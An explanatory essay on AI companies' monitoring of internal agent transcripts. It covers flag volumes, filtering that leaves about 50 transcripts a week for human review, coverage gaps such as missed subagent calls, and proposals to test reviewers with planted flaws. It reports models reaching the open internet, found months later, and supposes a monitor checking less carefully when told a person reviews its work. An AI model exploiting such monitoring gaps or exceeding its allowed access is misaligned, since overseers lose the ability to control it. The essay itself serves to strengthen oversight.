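At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. Other models filter and summarize the flags, and people then read about 50 of the transcripts, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The filtering therefore removes about 1,999 of every 2,000 flagged transcripts before a person sees them.

Those reviewers are researchers who specialize in controlling untrusted AI systems, according to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), which summarizes a risk report that Anthropic published in August. Despite this expertise, they can't notice a problem that never reaches them. They almost always finish a review within a week of the transcript, and sooner when a model is new.

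Anthropic's coverage was also less complete than OpenAI's. The monitors checked every conversation of some kinds but only samples of others, in some cases less than 1%. METR, an outside organization that tests AI models, found that the monitoring left out traffic from outside Claude Code and missed calls to subagents, the helper agents that an agent starts. Anthropic has since extended the monitoring to most other internal use of agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

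Companies test these systems with artificial transcripts in which an agent does something harmful. To find out how many of those cases would lead to action, they need the result of every step:

share escalated = share monitored × share flagged × share that survives the filters × share that reviewers escalate.

Each factor is a share of what the previous step passed on, so multiplying them does not require the steps to be independent. Suppose the company monitors everything and flags 95% of the harmful transcripts, the filters keep half of those, and reviewers recognize 80% of the harmful transcripts they see. Then only 38% of the harmful transcripts lead to action, even though the company can truthfully say that its monitor catches 95%.

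GovAI found that neither company publishes enough to complete this calculation. Anthropic reports how many artificial attacks its monitors flag, but not how many pass the filters and reach a person. GovAI recommends that companies report the share that reaches a person, the share that reviewers then escalate, coverage, and the delay before detection. It also recommends that they make the artificial attacks resemble real ones.

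Human review is the least tested step. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate either the summaries or the human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws among the agents' real work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration already does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds.

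Because reviewers read so few cases, planting flaws among them would be easy, but measuring the catch rate would be slow. If a company added five flawed cases a week to the 50 that Anthropic's reviewers read, it would have 65 results after three months. A catch rate of 80% would then have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reviewers who suspected a test might also try harder than usual and inflate the result, but a rough figure would still be better than none. Planting flaws earlier, in the agents' work itself, would also test the filters.

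Human capacity also limits what a company can do in an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review, reviewers clearing 50 a week would take about two years. Staff could work faster or bring in help, as Pistillo and colleagues accept, but the agents might still be producing new flags in the meantime.

A problem that nobody is looking for can stay hidden even longer. In 2026 Anthropic searched 481 million old transcripts and found cases in which its models had reached the open internet. The search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and the company found a January incident only in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic could find the incident because it had kept the records, but by then it was too late to intervene.

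### Who is responsible for a miss

An employee who uses an agent may assume that the company's monitors will catch anything dangerous. The team that runs the monitors may tolerate some misses because employees read the code. A reviewer who sees only what the filters pass on may assume that the rest is harmless. Each assumption is reasonable on its own, but together they can leave a failure that nobody looks for. Unlike the people monitoring the Berlin chemical plant, who knew that they had the same job as their partners, these people have different jobs and may have only a vague idea of what the others check.

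Employees already appear to rely on the other checks. Pistillo and colleagues quote an AI company's admission that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". The pressure to do so is strong because teams in a hurry see every human check as a delay, and Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input.

A monitoring model could check less carefully if its instructions mention that a person will review its decisions, even though it cannot feel less obliged to act. A developer can test for this by running the same cases with and without that sentence. If the catch rate is lower with the sentence included, the developer can delete it, which is easier than getting two people who share a task to work as if each were alone.

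A model also cannot bear responsibility the way an employee can, because it does not lose a job or a license when it misses something. The responsibility stays with the people who decided to rely on it. Other people chose the monitor, its coverage, the filters and the number of staff, but the reviewer would be the obvious person to blame because her title suggests that she was the last line of defense. She would be in the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. She had no chance to catch a harmful transcript if it was among the 99,950 flagged ones that nobody read that week.

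A company can make responsibility clearer by assigning decisions before anything goes wrong. One person would be responsible for which agents the monitors cover. At OpenAI, that person would have had to approve leaving out the cybersecurity tests. A second person would be responsible for what the filters discard, and someone on duty could stop a run without asking permission.

Some decisions may be too important to leave to agents. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list decisions that only people may make, such as starting a large training run or deploying a new model internally. This does little if the person responsible approves whatever an agent recommends, so they also suggest giving her deliberately flawed proposals and recording how many she rejects.
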